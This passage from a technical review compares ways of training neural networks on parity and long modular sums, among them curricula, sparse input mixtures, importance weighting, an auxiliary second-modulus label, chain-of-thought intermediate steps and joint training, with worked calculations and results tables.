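Cornacchia and Mossel's comparison changes both the order of the examples and the examples themselves, since the network without a curriculum never sees biased inputs. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) isolates the effect of order. Two networks train on data from the same mixture, in which a share ρ of the inputs is sparse (here, mostly +1, with mean μ) and the rest are uniform. One network trains on shuffled examples throughout. The other trains first on the sparse examples, which the experimenter picks out by counting the −1 entries, and then on the whole set.

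Their positive theorem concerns a two-layer network that learns a parity with a fixed number k of relevant entries, one layer at a time. If ρ is at most about 1/√d, the curriculum reaches an accuracy of 1 − ε within about d/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For shuffled examples, they bound the accuracy of any fully connected network whose initial parameters do not favour particular entries:

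$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac12 + \frac{TPA}{\tau}\left(\binom{d}{k}^{-1} + C_k\,\rho^2\mu^{4k} + \frac1B\right)^{1/2}$$

T is the number of steps, P the number of parameters, A the largest gradient allowed, τ the size of the random noise added to each update, B the batch size, and C_k a constant that depends on k. If T, P and 1/τ are each about d, and A is about 1, the factor in front of the bracket is about d³. The bound then keeps accuracy close to one half only if ρ is well below 1/d³, k is at least 6, and B is at least about 1/ρ².

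For instance, if ρ is below 1/d⁴, the curriculum needs on the order of d steps, while shuffled training needs at least on the order of d². But these conditions are extreme: with d = 100, even ρ = 1/d³ means one sparse example in a million and batches of about 10^12 examples. The proof of the lower bound also relies on the added noise, because no known technique proves such bounds for ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

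Their experiments cover more realistic cases. They trained a network with four hidden layers on the parity of 5 out of 100 entries, with μ = 0.98, so that a sparse input had one −1 on average. The curriculum cut the number of distinct examples needed by the most when ρ was 1 per cent. With the curriculum, the number of training steps hardly depended on ρ, but with shuffled examples it grew as ρ shrank. When sparse inputs were common, the curriculum saved few or no steps, and at ρ = 50 per cent it made training slower.

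The curriculum's benefit also depended on the rule. It hardly helped when the rule was half the sum of a two-entry product and a six-entry product. When the rule combined a five-entry product with a separate six-entry product, the curriculum helped the network learn the five-entry product but not the six-entry one.

### Why a fixed mixture did better on modular addition

Saxena and colleagues compared their fixed mixture with curricula of this two-stage kind. They called a list easy if at least half of its entries were zero. The first stage used only easy lists, either for 1, 3 or 10 per cent of training or until the loss fell below a threshold. The second stage used either the remaining lists or the whole mixture. They also tried several learning rates and weight decays (a penalty on large parameters), and report the best curriculum they found. The table gives τ-accuracy at τ = 0.005 for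 q = 257, averaged over eight runs, with the spread that they report:

| N | Fixed mixture | Best curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.7% ± 0.0 | 99.7% ± 0.0 |
| 32 | 99.3% ± 0.1 | 98.8% ± 0.4 |
| 64 | 98.5% ± 0.3 | 95.7% ± 2.8 |
| 128 | 95.8% ± 0.5 | 85.1% ± 10.3 |

At N = 128, the curriculum was 10 to 15 percentage points behind for all four moduli tested, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Its results also varied much more from run to run.

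This is consistent with the theorem, whose lower bound for shuffled training applies when sparse examples are so rare that they barely affect the gradient. With 128 entries, 1/d³ is one example in about two million. By direct calculation, 31 per cent of the fixed mixture at N = 128 counts as easy, or about 78 lists in every batch of 250. The network therefore trains on easier sums throughout, without a separate stage, and it learns the shorter sums first anyway. In the parity experiments, too, the curriculum stopped helping when sparse inputs were common.

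A large share of easy lists explains why the curriculum adds little, but not why it loses 10 points. The learning rate may be one reason, since in the standard runs it is highest near the beginning of training. If the curriculum runs used the same schedule, their largest updates came from lists unlike those in the test.

What counts as an easy input also differs between the two studies. In the easy set at N = 128, lists have 34 filled entries on average, and uniform training had already failed at 18. The sparse parity inputs had one −1 on average. The closest equivalents, lists with one or two filled entries, make up only 0.8 per cent of the mixture, which is close to the share at which the parity curriculum saved the most examples. A curriculum that starts with these lists and gradually lengthens them might therefore do better. However, Saxena and colleagues report that other ways of ranking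 difficulty gave similar results.

A fixed mixture also avoids having to choose when to switch stages. In work on positive distribution shift, Medvedev and colleagues conjecture that a single training distribution can broadly replace a curriculum. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) supports this with experiments on semiautomata, which are machines that update an internal state as they read each symbol, such as one that tracks running parity. In these experiments, a mixture of answer lengths could itself act as a helpful distribution shift and was simpler to use than a curriculum.

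Curricula may still be useful when the difficulty is in fitting the training data. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) found that when the training set was large, transformers failed to fit even the training examples of a parity within 10,000 steps. The paper uses this finding to motivate a curriculum for parities, and a 90/10 split worked best.

### The weights for sparse lists

Importance weighting would correct the mismatch without changing the sampler. The density ratio has an exact formula for the sparse method. Suppose a list x has s nonzero entries. The sampler can produce it by filling any n positions that include those s, provided that the other n − s filled positions happen to receive a 0. Adding up these possibilities gives

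$$P_{tr}(x) = \sum_{n=s}^{N} g(n)\,\frac{\binom{N-s}{n-s}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,q^{-n}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{q^{-N}}{P_{tr}(x)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the n filled positions include all s nonzero ones. For zero-free lists (s = N), this gives the maximum found earlier, C_N. For N = 16 and q = 257, the weights are:

| Zeros in the list | Weight | Share of training lists | Share of total weight |
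|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 14% | 94% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 11% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 0.020 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.000006 | 7% | 0.00004% |

Most training lists therefore count for almost nothing. The effective sample size measures this loss as the number of equally weighted examples that would give a roughly equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{tr}[w^2]} = \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{te}[w]}$$

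The second step uses the fact that the weights average to 1 over the training distribution. Since no weight exceeds C_N, the effective size is at least about n/C_N. At q = 257, it is 16 per cent of n for N = 16 and 6 per cent for N = 128. A set of 10 million lists then has an effective size of about 1.6 million for N = 16 and 640,000 for N = 128. For a batch of 250, the effective sizes are about 40 and 16.

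There is a more serious problem. The risk identity also holds for gradients, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{tr}\left[w\,\nabla L\right] = \mathbb{E}_{te}\left[\nabla L\right]$$

Weighted training on sparse lists has the same average gradient as unweighted training on uniform lists, but with more noise. Applying the weights from the start cancels the correlations that make sparse lists useful. Taking the square root of the weights would hardly help, because at N = 16 a list with one nonzero entry has a weight of about 3 × 10^−34. The experimenter would have to delay any weighting until the network has largely learned the rule.

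### Whether weights still matter in large networks

Weighting the training loss is much older than its use in deep learning, and Shimodaira's 2000 paper is a standard reference for it. Weighting helps mainly when a model is too simple to represent the rule. Such a model must make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. A large network may be able to fit every training example, in which case it doesn't have to trade accuracy on some examples for accuracy on others.

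In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and weighted the loss on the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had largely disappeared. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed on an average of 82 per cent of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78 per cent). The effect also faded in a language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases.

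A theoretical result about linear classifiers motivated the experiments. When a classifier can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss keeps enlarging the parameters, and the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss. The boundary approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, limits this growth, and in the experiments it restored some of the effect of weighting. Batch normalisation also restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction then depends on the regularisation setting, which has no obvious connection to the density ratio.

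*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains the fading effect in terms of margins and the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes an alternative, importance tempering, which aims to improve the decision boundaries of networks with more parameters than they need.

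These findings may not carry over to modular addition. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, whereas the sparse method needs a weight for each input. The fading of the weights' effect also depends on the network fitting the training set completely. A network trained on 10 million lists of 128 numbers probably does not, since it makes errors on 4 per cent of uniform lists even at τ = 0.005, so the weights could still influence which errors remain. With 100,000 lists repeated 1,000 times, the network could come much closer to a complete fit, and the weights might matter less.

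Importance weighting appears to be untested on these arithmetic tasks. Saxena and colleagues did not try it, and Kikuchi and colleagues avoid the mismatch by changing some of the training labels. In arithmetic, an experimenter who can generate new lists has the simpler option of finishing training on uniform ones, which gives the same average gradient as weighting without reducing the effective sample size. None of the curricula in Saxena and colleagues' list of settings ends this way, although Cornacchia and Mossel's parity curriculum does. A direct test would start from a network trained on the sparse mixture and compare two final stages of equal length, one on weighted sparse lists and one on uniform lists.

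## Changing the training targets instead of the inputs

Uniform training lists already match a uniform test, so they need no weights and no correction at the end of training. But the answer modulo q doesn't correlate with any single entry or partial sum, which is a drawback. Kikuchi and colleagues keep the lists uniform and change some of the answers. The density ratio is then 1 for every list, which removes the covariate shift that their Proposition 1 was meant to expose.

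### A second modulus for some of the labels

Let S be the ordinary sum of the N entries. The method chooses a whole number K larger than 1 and gives each training example one of two labels:

$$y = \begin{cases} S \bmod q & \text{with probability } 1-r \\ S \bmod Kq & \text{with probability } r \end{cases}$$

With N = 4, q = 7 and K = 3, the auxiliary modulus is 21. The list 5, 6, 2, 4 sums to 17, which wraps twice around 7 but never reaches 21, so its main label is 3 and its auxiliary label is 17. The list 6, 6, 5, 6 sums to 23, which wraps three times around 7 and once around 21, so both labels are 2.

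The auxiliary label always determines the main one. Subtracting multiples of 21 also subtracts multiples of 7, so reducing 17 modulo 7 gives 3, the main label. If c is the number of wraps around q, then

$$S \bmod Kq = (S \bmod q) + q\,(c \bmod K)$$

For the first list, the auxiliary label is 3 + 7 × 2 = 17. It contains both the main answer and the number of wraps modulo K. The main label does not determine the auxiliary one, since an answer of 3 could go with 3, 10 or 17. Because the auxiliary label contains the main answer, training on it does not teach the network wrong answers, whereas training on a different rule usually would.

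To compute the auxiliary label, the experimenter must know how many times the sum wrapped, and Kikuchi and colleagues store this number with each example. Anyone who generates the sums can easily record it. But someone attacking Learning with Errors sees only answers already reduced modulo q and cannot recover the number of wraps without knowing the secret. The method could still help an attacker pretrain a network on ordinary modular sums, a step that Saxena and colleagues suggest for future work.

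### Two ways to build it into the network

With token embeddings, the network has an output for every number from 0 to Kq − 1. The input doesn't show which of the two labels an example will have, so for the list 5, 6, 2, 4, an ideal network would give the answer 3 a probability of 1 − r and the answer 17 a probability of r. At test time, the experimenter reads only the first q outputs. This is safe because an auxiliary label below q always equals the main label, so the auxiliary examples never add probability to a wrong answer in that range.

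The network has Kq outputs, which is 2,056 for q = 257 and K = 8 but would be almost 8 million for q = 974,269 with the same K. For large moduli, Kikuchi and colleagues therefore use a dual angular embedding, which represents each number x by two points on the unit circle, at the angles 2πx/q and 2πx/(Kq). The network also outputs two points. During training, the loss on the second output point replaces the loss on the first with probability r, but only the first point counts at test time.

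The dual embedding changes the inputs as well as the targets. The network receives four coordinates for each number instead of two, and the numbers 0 and q − 1 are no longer neighbours on the second circle. The sparse method uses only the first circle. Training on sparse lists with both circles would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra coordinates.

### Fewer wraps or a stronger signal?

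Kikuchi and colleagues explain the method by the number of wraps. A uniform list wraps only 1/K as often around Kq as around q. Ignoring the rounding again, the average over both kinds of label is

$$\left(1-r+\frac{r}{K}\right)\frac{N(q-1)}{2q}$$

For long lists, the sparse method has about two thirds as many wraps as uniform training. Dividing the bracket by 2/3 therefore compares the two methods, and a ratio of 1 means they reduce wraps equally. Kikuchi and colleagues report a ratio close to 1 for the values of K and r that work well.

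The evidence for this is mixed. For each setting, they searched K from 4 to 9 and r from 0.1 to 0.4, and list the 28 pairs they chose. By direct calculation, eight of these pairs have ratios between 1.26 and 1.39, including K = 4 with r = 0.1 and K = 9 with r = 0.1. No pair in the search has a ratio below 0.97, so the search could not have shown that a lower ratio works better. In a wider search, accuracy fell at K = 2, although K = 2 with r = 0.7 has a ratio of 0.98.

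A more basic problem is that more wraps don't necessarily make the task harder to learn, as the constant-filler test also showed for sparse lists. If the experimenter computed the angular auxiliary target from x + q instead of x for every entry, the entries would average about 1.5q instead of 0.5q, which would triple the number of wraps. But every auxiliary answer would shift by the same constant, Nq modulo Kq, so the task would be no harder to learn.

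The covariance between an entry and the answer offers a better explanation. Its size is |m|^(N−1)(1 − |m|²), where m, the mean of an entry as a point on the circle, is zero for uniform entries and modulus q. With modulus Kq, the same entries cover only an arc of length 1/K of the circle, so their mean no longer vanishes:

$$|m| = \frac{\sin(\pi/K)}{q\,\sin(\pi/Kq)} \approx \frac{\sin(\pi/K)}{\pi/K}$$

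This is about 0.64 for K = 2, 0.90 for K = 4 and 0.97 for K = 8. The table gives the resulting covariance between one entry and the auxiliary answer, with the corresponding value for the main answer on sparse lists in the last column.

| N | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 6 | K = 8 | Sparse lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0007 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.0023 |
| 32 | 0.0000005 | 0.0073 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.0006 |
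| 64 | below 10^−12 | 0.00025 | 0.0048 | 0.0099 | 0.00013 |
| 128 | below 10^−24 | 0.0000003 | 0.00025 | 0.0019 | 0.00003 |

Partial sums also become informative. With N = 64 and K = 6, the covariance between the auxiliary label and the sum of half the entries is 0.22. The auxiliary label therefore gives gradient training a signal on uniform lists. The main label still provides none, so the main output can benefit only through the layers that the two outputs share. Once those layers represent the sum, the main output only has to learn to reduce it modulo q.

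This explanation accounts for the poor results at K = 2, where the signal almost disappears for long lists. It also predicts that K should grow with the length of the list. The covariance is largest when K is about 1.28 times √(N + 1), which is 5.3 for N = 16, 7.4 for N = 32, 10.3 for N = 64 and 14.6 for N = 128. With the angular embedding, the chosen values of K were:

| N | K with the strongest signal | Chosen K |
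|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.3 | 5 or 6 |
| 32 | 7.4 | 4, once 6 |
| 64 | 10.3 | 4 |
| 128 | 14.6 | 6 or 8 |

The prediction fits well at N = 16. At N = 128 it at least gets the direction right, since the search stopped at 9. It fails at N = 64, where K = 4 was best for all six moduli even though the signal is about 40 times as strong at K = 8.

One possible reason is that a larger K magnifies errors. The main angle is K times the auxiliary angle, so an error of 0.1 per cent of a turn on the auxiliary circle becomes 0.4 per cent on the main circle for K = 4 and 0.8 per cent for K = 8. A small K would then be preferable as long as its signal is strong enough to start training. The signal for K = 4 is about twice as strong as that of sparse lists at N = 64, but a hundred times weaker at N = 128. This would explain why the chosen K jumps between the two lengths, though it is an explanation after the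 fact.

The chosen values are also weak evidence about the best K, because Kikuchi and colleagues selected them using only 100,000 lists. With 1 million lists, N = 32 and q = 257, the chosen pair reached 88.5 per cent match accuracy, below the average of 93.5 per cent for the 24 pairs in the search. The best pair reached 99.0 per cent. At N = 64 and q = 433, the pairs that did well had K between 5 and 7, while the chosen pair had K = 4. Repeating the search with more lists and larger K would be a fairer test of the prediction.

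### Accuracy by length, modulus and number of lists

With the angular embedding, match accuracy on uniform test lists was:

| N | q | Auxiliary, 100,000 lists | Sparse, 100,000 lists | Auxiliary, 1 million lists | Sparse, 1 million lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97 | 98.9% | 32.2% | 99.9% | 92.6% |
| 16 | 433 | 80.7% | 6.8% | 98.5% | 45.7% |
| 32 | 97 | 95.6% | 4.2% | 99.6% | 81.1% |
| 32 | 433 | 57.5% | 0.9% | 92.2% | 27.7% |
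| 64 | 97 | 83.2% | 0.9% | 97.4% | 58.7% |
| 64 | 433 | 29.0% | 0.2% | 53.8% | 11.4% |

The auxiliary modulus was better in every case. In most of these settings it needed only a tenth as many lists to beat the sparse method. Like the sparse method, it loses accuracy when the lists get longer or the modulus gets larger.

Token embeddings gave lower accuracy. With 1 million lists and q = 31, the auxiliary modulus reached 99.4 per cent at N = 8 and 96.5 per cent at N = 32, while the sparse method dropped from 98.6 to 38.7 per cent over the same range. At q = 257, the auxiliary modulus reached 34.0 per cent at N = 8 and 12.6 per cent at N = 32, and the sparse method stayed at chance.

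The search over K and r doesn't explain the advantage. With 1 million lists, even the worst of the 24 pairs of K and r scored higher than the sparse method in all 18 settings, although in one setting both were at chance. For N = 64 and q = 433, for example, the worst pair reached 34.0 per cent and the sparse method 11.4.

The number of updates matters more for interpreting the comparison, because ten passes through 1 million lists leave the sparse method undertrained. The table therefore also includes the 100-pass runs of Saxena and colleagues. All τ-accuracies in the table are for q = 257 and assume a tolerance of 0.005.

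| N | Sparse, 1 million lists, 10 passes | Sparse, 1 million lists, 100 passes | Auxiliary, 1 million lists, 10 passes | Sparse, 10 million lists, 10 passes | Auxiliary, 10 million lists, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92.1% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| 32 | 82.4% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 53.3% | 98.4% | 98.1% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 5.0% | 92.7% | 96.4% | 93.9% | 100.0% |

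With ten times as many passes, the sparse method matches the auxiliary modulus up to N = 64 and falls 3.7 points behind at N = 128. The auxiliary modulus clearly saves training time, but the evidence that it also needs fewer distinct lists is weaker. With 10 million lists and 400,000 updates for each method, the auxiliary modulus scored about 100 per cent at N = 128 and the sparse method scored 93.9. Saxena and colleagues originally reported 96.1 per cent for the sparse method in this setting, so the true difference may be closer to four points than six.

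The paper's headline result needs correcting because the abstract and the results table disagree. The abstract, which the conference listing of Kikuchi and colleagues repeats, gives a τ-accuracy of 97.0 per cent for N = 64 and q = 974,269 after training on 100,000 lists. For the sparse method, it gives 9.5 per cent on the same amount of data and 93.9 per cent on 1 million lists. In the results table, all three figures are for N = 128, the first two with 1 million lists and the third with 10 million. For N = 64, the table gives 97.8 per cent against 55.8 per cent with 1 million lists, and it has no results for 100,000 lists.

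The tolerances are inconsistent too. They are 0.01 and 0.05 in the text but 0.1 and 0.05 in the table's headings. Based on the chance level discussed earlier, the narrower one is probably 0.005. The wider one is probably 0.01, because the sparse method's scores in that column are close to those that Saxena and colleagues published for 0.01. These errors don't change which method did better, but they make the absolute scores easy to misread.

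### Sensitivity to the architecture

Kikuchi and colleagues also trained the auxiliary method in the sixteen network configurations in which the sparse method had seemed fragile, with N = 8, q = 97 and token embeddings. The auxiliary method achieved high accuracy only in the eight configurations without dropout, although they conclude that it does so whatever the architecture. In those eight, its match accuracy was between 73.5 and 92.5 per cent, compared with between 1.1 and 74.9 per cent for the sparse method.

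Dropout reduced the new method's accuracy in all eight remaining configurations, to between 14.2 and 35.2 per cent. It raised the sparse method's accuracy in seven of the eight. The results with dropout for the configurations with normalisation before each sublayer were:

| Initial parameters | Bias terms | Auxiliary modulus | Sparse method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Yes | 33.9% | 10.2% |
| Small | No | 33.8% | 4.8% |
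| Default | Yes | 17.5% | 97.2% |
| Default | No | 14.2% | 98.5% |

The sparse method achieved the highest score in the experiment, 98.5 per cent. In the main comparison at this size, which used no dropout, the auxiliary modulus scored 90.1 per cent and the sparse method 74.9. Adding dropout to the same sparse network would have put the sparse method ahead. A fair comparison would tune the architecture separately for each method.

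### Intermediate answers for parity

The auxiliary label adds one piece of information to the final answer. Other methods give the network a sequence of intermediate answers, often called a chain of thought. For the list 5, 6, 2, 4 and q = 7, the intermediate answers could be the running sums modulo 7 (5, 4, 6 and 3), so that each step adds only two numbers.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analyse this approach for the parity of k hidden entries out of d. They multiply the k entries in pairs, then multiply the products in pairs, and so on until one number remains. With k = 8, this takes four products, then two, then one. A one-layer transformer produces the k − 1 products one at a time, and each product is added to its input for the next.

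During training, the loss compares every intermediate product with its correct value. In the simplest version, called teacher forcing, the network also receives the correct earlier products as input, even if its own were wrong. Kim and Suzuki prove that with teacher forcing, one gradient update is enough to learn any such parity, given slightly more than d² examples.

The proof again relies on correlations. At the start, the transformer attends equally to all earlier positions. The gradient for an intermediate product x_m contains averages of x_m x_a x_b over the training examples, for all pairs of positions a and b. This average is exactly 1 for the correct pair, where x_m = x_a x_b, and close to zero for other pairs. The update therefore raises attention mainly at the two correct positions.

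Intermediate labels make the search much smaller. For a parity of 32 entries out of 64, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 possible sets of entries, but only 2,016 possible pairs of entries at the first level.

Kim and Suzuki tested the theory with 100,000 uniform inputs of 64 entries and hidden parities of 8, 16 and 32. For k = 32:

- A network trained only on the final answer did no better than guessing.
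- A network trained on the intermediate products without teacher forcing learned some of them but still failed on the final answer, because early errors spread to later steps.
- Teacher forcing solved the task.
- A network without teacher forcing also solved it when a filter blocked each level until the previous one gave informative outputs.

All the successful versions need correct labels for the intermediate products. Whoever writes these labels must already know which entries are relevant, and the labels reveal this to the network. The network must also generate the intermediate products at test time. The auxiliary modulus requires neither the labels nor this extra generation, but it assumes that the experimenter knows the full sum. Kim and Suzuki's transformer also contains a fixed function that turns the average of two ±1 entries into their product, so each step was easier for it than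 for an ordinary network.

### The order of digits and the numbers carried

For ordinary addition, changing the order of the answer's digits can be enough. To write 128 + 367 = 495 from left to right, a network must produce the 4 first, and this digit can depend on carries from every column to its right. Lee and colleagues reversed the answer to 594, so the network starts with the units and needs only two digits and a carry at each step. Each step then has 200 possible inputs, compared with a million possible pairs of three-digit inputs for the leading digit.

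They trained small transformers with about 10.6 million parameters on four formats. Models trained on the plain format never reached 100 per cent accuracy, but those trained on the reversed format did. The other two formats showed the calculation before the answer. The shorter one gave the digit and the carry for each column, here 5 and 1, then 9 and 0, then 4 and 0. The longer one also showed the remaining digits at every step. The more detail the format contained, the fewer examples the network needed, although each example was longer.

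Reversing the digits of the answer requires no new information, so it is the easiest of these changes to make. It works only when parts of the answer depend on few parts of the input. For a sum modulo 257, even the last digit of the answer depends on how many times the sum wraps around, and therefore on every entry. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models, they found that reversed answers can also interfere with what the models had learned from ordinary text.

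Multiplication is harder because the middle digits combine many products. Let a_i and b_j be the digits of the two factors, counted from the units. The calculation for digit k of the answer is

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where r_k is the carry into the next column. For 12 × 34, the units give 2 × 4 = 8. The tens give 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds give 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408.

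In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. With standard training, it got fewer than 1 per cent of the products right. Counting from the units end, it learned the first, second and last digits of the product quickly and the third later, but it never learned the four between the third and the last. A twelve-layer network did no better.

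They then attached an extra linear output to two attention heads and trained it to predict the running sum ĉ_k at each digit. The same two-layer network reached 99 per cent. Like the auxiliary label in modular addition, the running sum is a less reduced version of the answer that also records how much the reduction removed.

However, the running sums require more knowledge of the task. The experimenter must know a multiplication procedure, calculate eight intermediate values for each example, and decide where in the network to attach the extra outputs. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this fix is specific to multiplication. The auxiliary modulus is also specific to its task, and Kikuchi and colleagues leave modular multiplication to future work.

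Bai and colleagues attribute the failure of standard training to long-range dependencies, because each middle digit of the product depends on digits far apart in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that these dependencies are inherent to multiplication. Each step of school multiplication involves only two digits and a carry, so the paper attributes the difficulty to how the calculation is laid out for the network. If this is right, a better layout could make the extra targets unnecessary.

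### Training on several operations at once

An auxiliary task can also be a different operation. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on nested expressions, such as the maximum of 3 and the sum of 4 and 5, and measured how large a network had to be to learn each operation alone or together with others. Modular addition was among the hardest. Training on it together with easier operations, such as the maximum, the median or modular multiplication, reduced the number of parameters required by a factor of 2 to 7.

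Joint training on a similar task did not always help with addition. Alternating addition and subtraction, which is just as hard as addition, gave no benefit, and multiplication helped only when the modulus was not prime. With a modulus of 45, the jointly trained network's vectors for numbers formed groups according to the numbers' remainders after division by 3 and 5. Such groups did not appear for prime moduli.

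Both and colleagues propose that the network learns properties of numbers, such as their order and whether they are even, from easy operations and can then use these properties for addition. To test this, they shuffled the addition table at random, so that the results had no arithmetic pattern. Joint training with the maximum and median now made the shuffled table harder to learn, which supports their explanation.

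The results help explain why a second modulus is a good auxiliary task. The experiments on long lists use prime moduli, so modular multiplication would probably not help there. But the auxiliary modulus Kq is always a multiple of q, and with a suitable K it is easier to learn from uniform inputs than q is.

Joint training needs other operations whose structure matches the target task, and the input must specify which operation to perform. Unlike the experiments on long lists, the joint-training experiments used at most three operands per operation and had the networks write out intermediate steps. The results show that joint training can reduce the network size needed, but not that it would make sums of 64 or 128 numbers learnable.

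### Removing the intermediate steps again

Writing out intermediate steps makes every answer slower, so some researchers train with the steps first and then remove them. Bai and colleagues trained their other successful network this way, removing eight tokens of the written calculation after each pass through the data until only the factors and the answer remained. After 13 passes, the two-layer network answered every test product correctly without writing any steps.

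*Learning through Internalization* proves a similar result for parity. A simplified one-layer transformer first learns the parity with explicit steps, then keeps computing it correctly as training removes the steps one at a time. Learning the same parity directly from the final answers is computationally hard. The method needs intermediate labels at the start and a schedule for removing them, but the trained network can answer without generating the intermediate steps that an ordinary chain of thought requires.

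In the same paper, four-layer transformers also trained to add as many as 25 numbers modulo n, starting from a full list of running sums. Prime moduli were the hardest to learn without the running sums. Wider networks succeeded more often than deeper ones with the same number of parameters, so the networks probably did not just move each written step into its own layer.

Removing the steps made the networks less accurate outside the training distribution. They trained on uniform inputs, and their accuracy on inputs with unusually biased totals fell as they learned to skip more steps. The paper attributes this to shortcuts that work for typical training inputs but generalise worse than the explicit step-by-step calculation.

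The auxiliary modulus could have a similar weakness, because its training lists are all uniform. For N = 64, their sums average about 32q, with a standard deviation of 2.3q. A list with only eight nonzero entries has a sum of about 4q, which is twelve standard deviations below the average. The sparse method regularly trains on such lists, but the auxiliary modulus method never does. Kikuchi and colleagues tested their networks only on uniform lists, so it is unknown whether these networks can add when most entries are zero.
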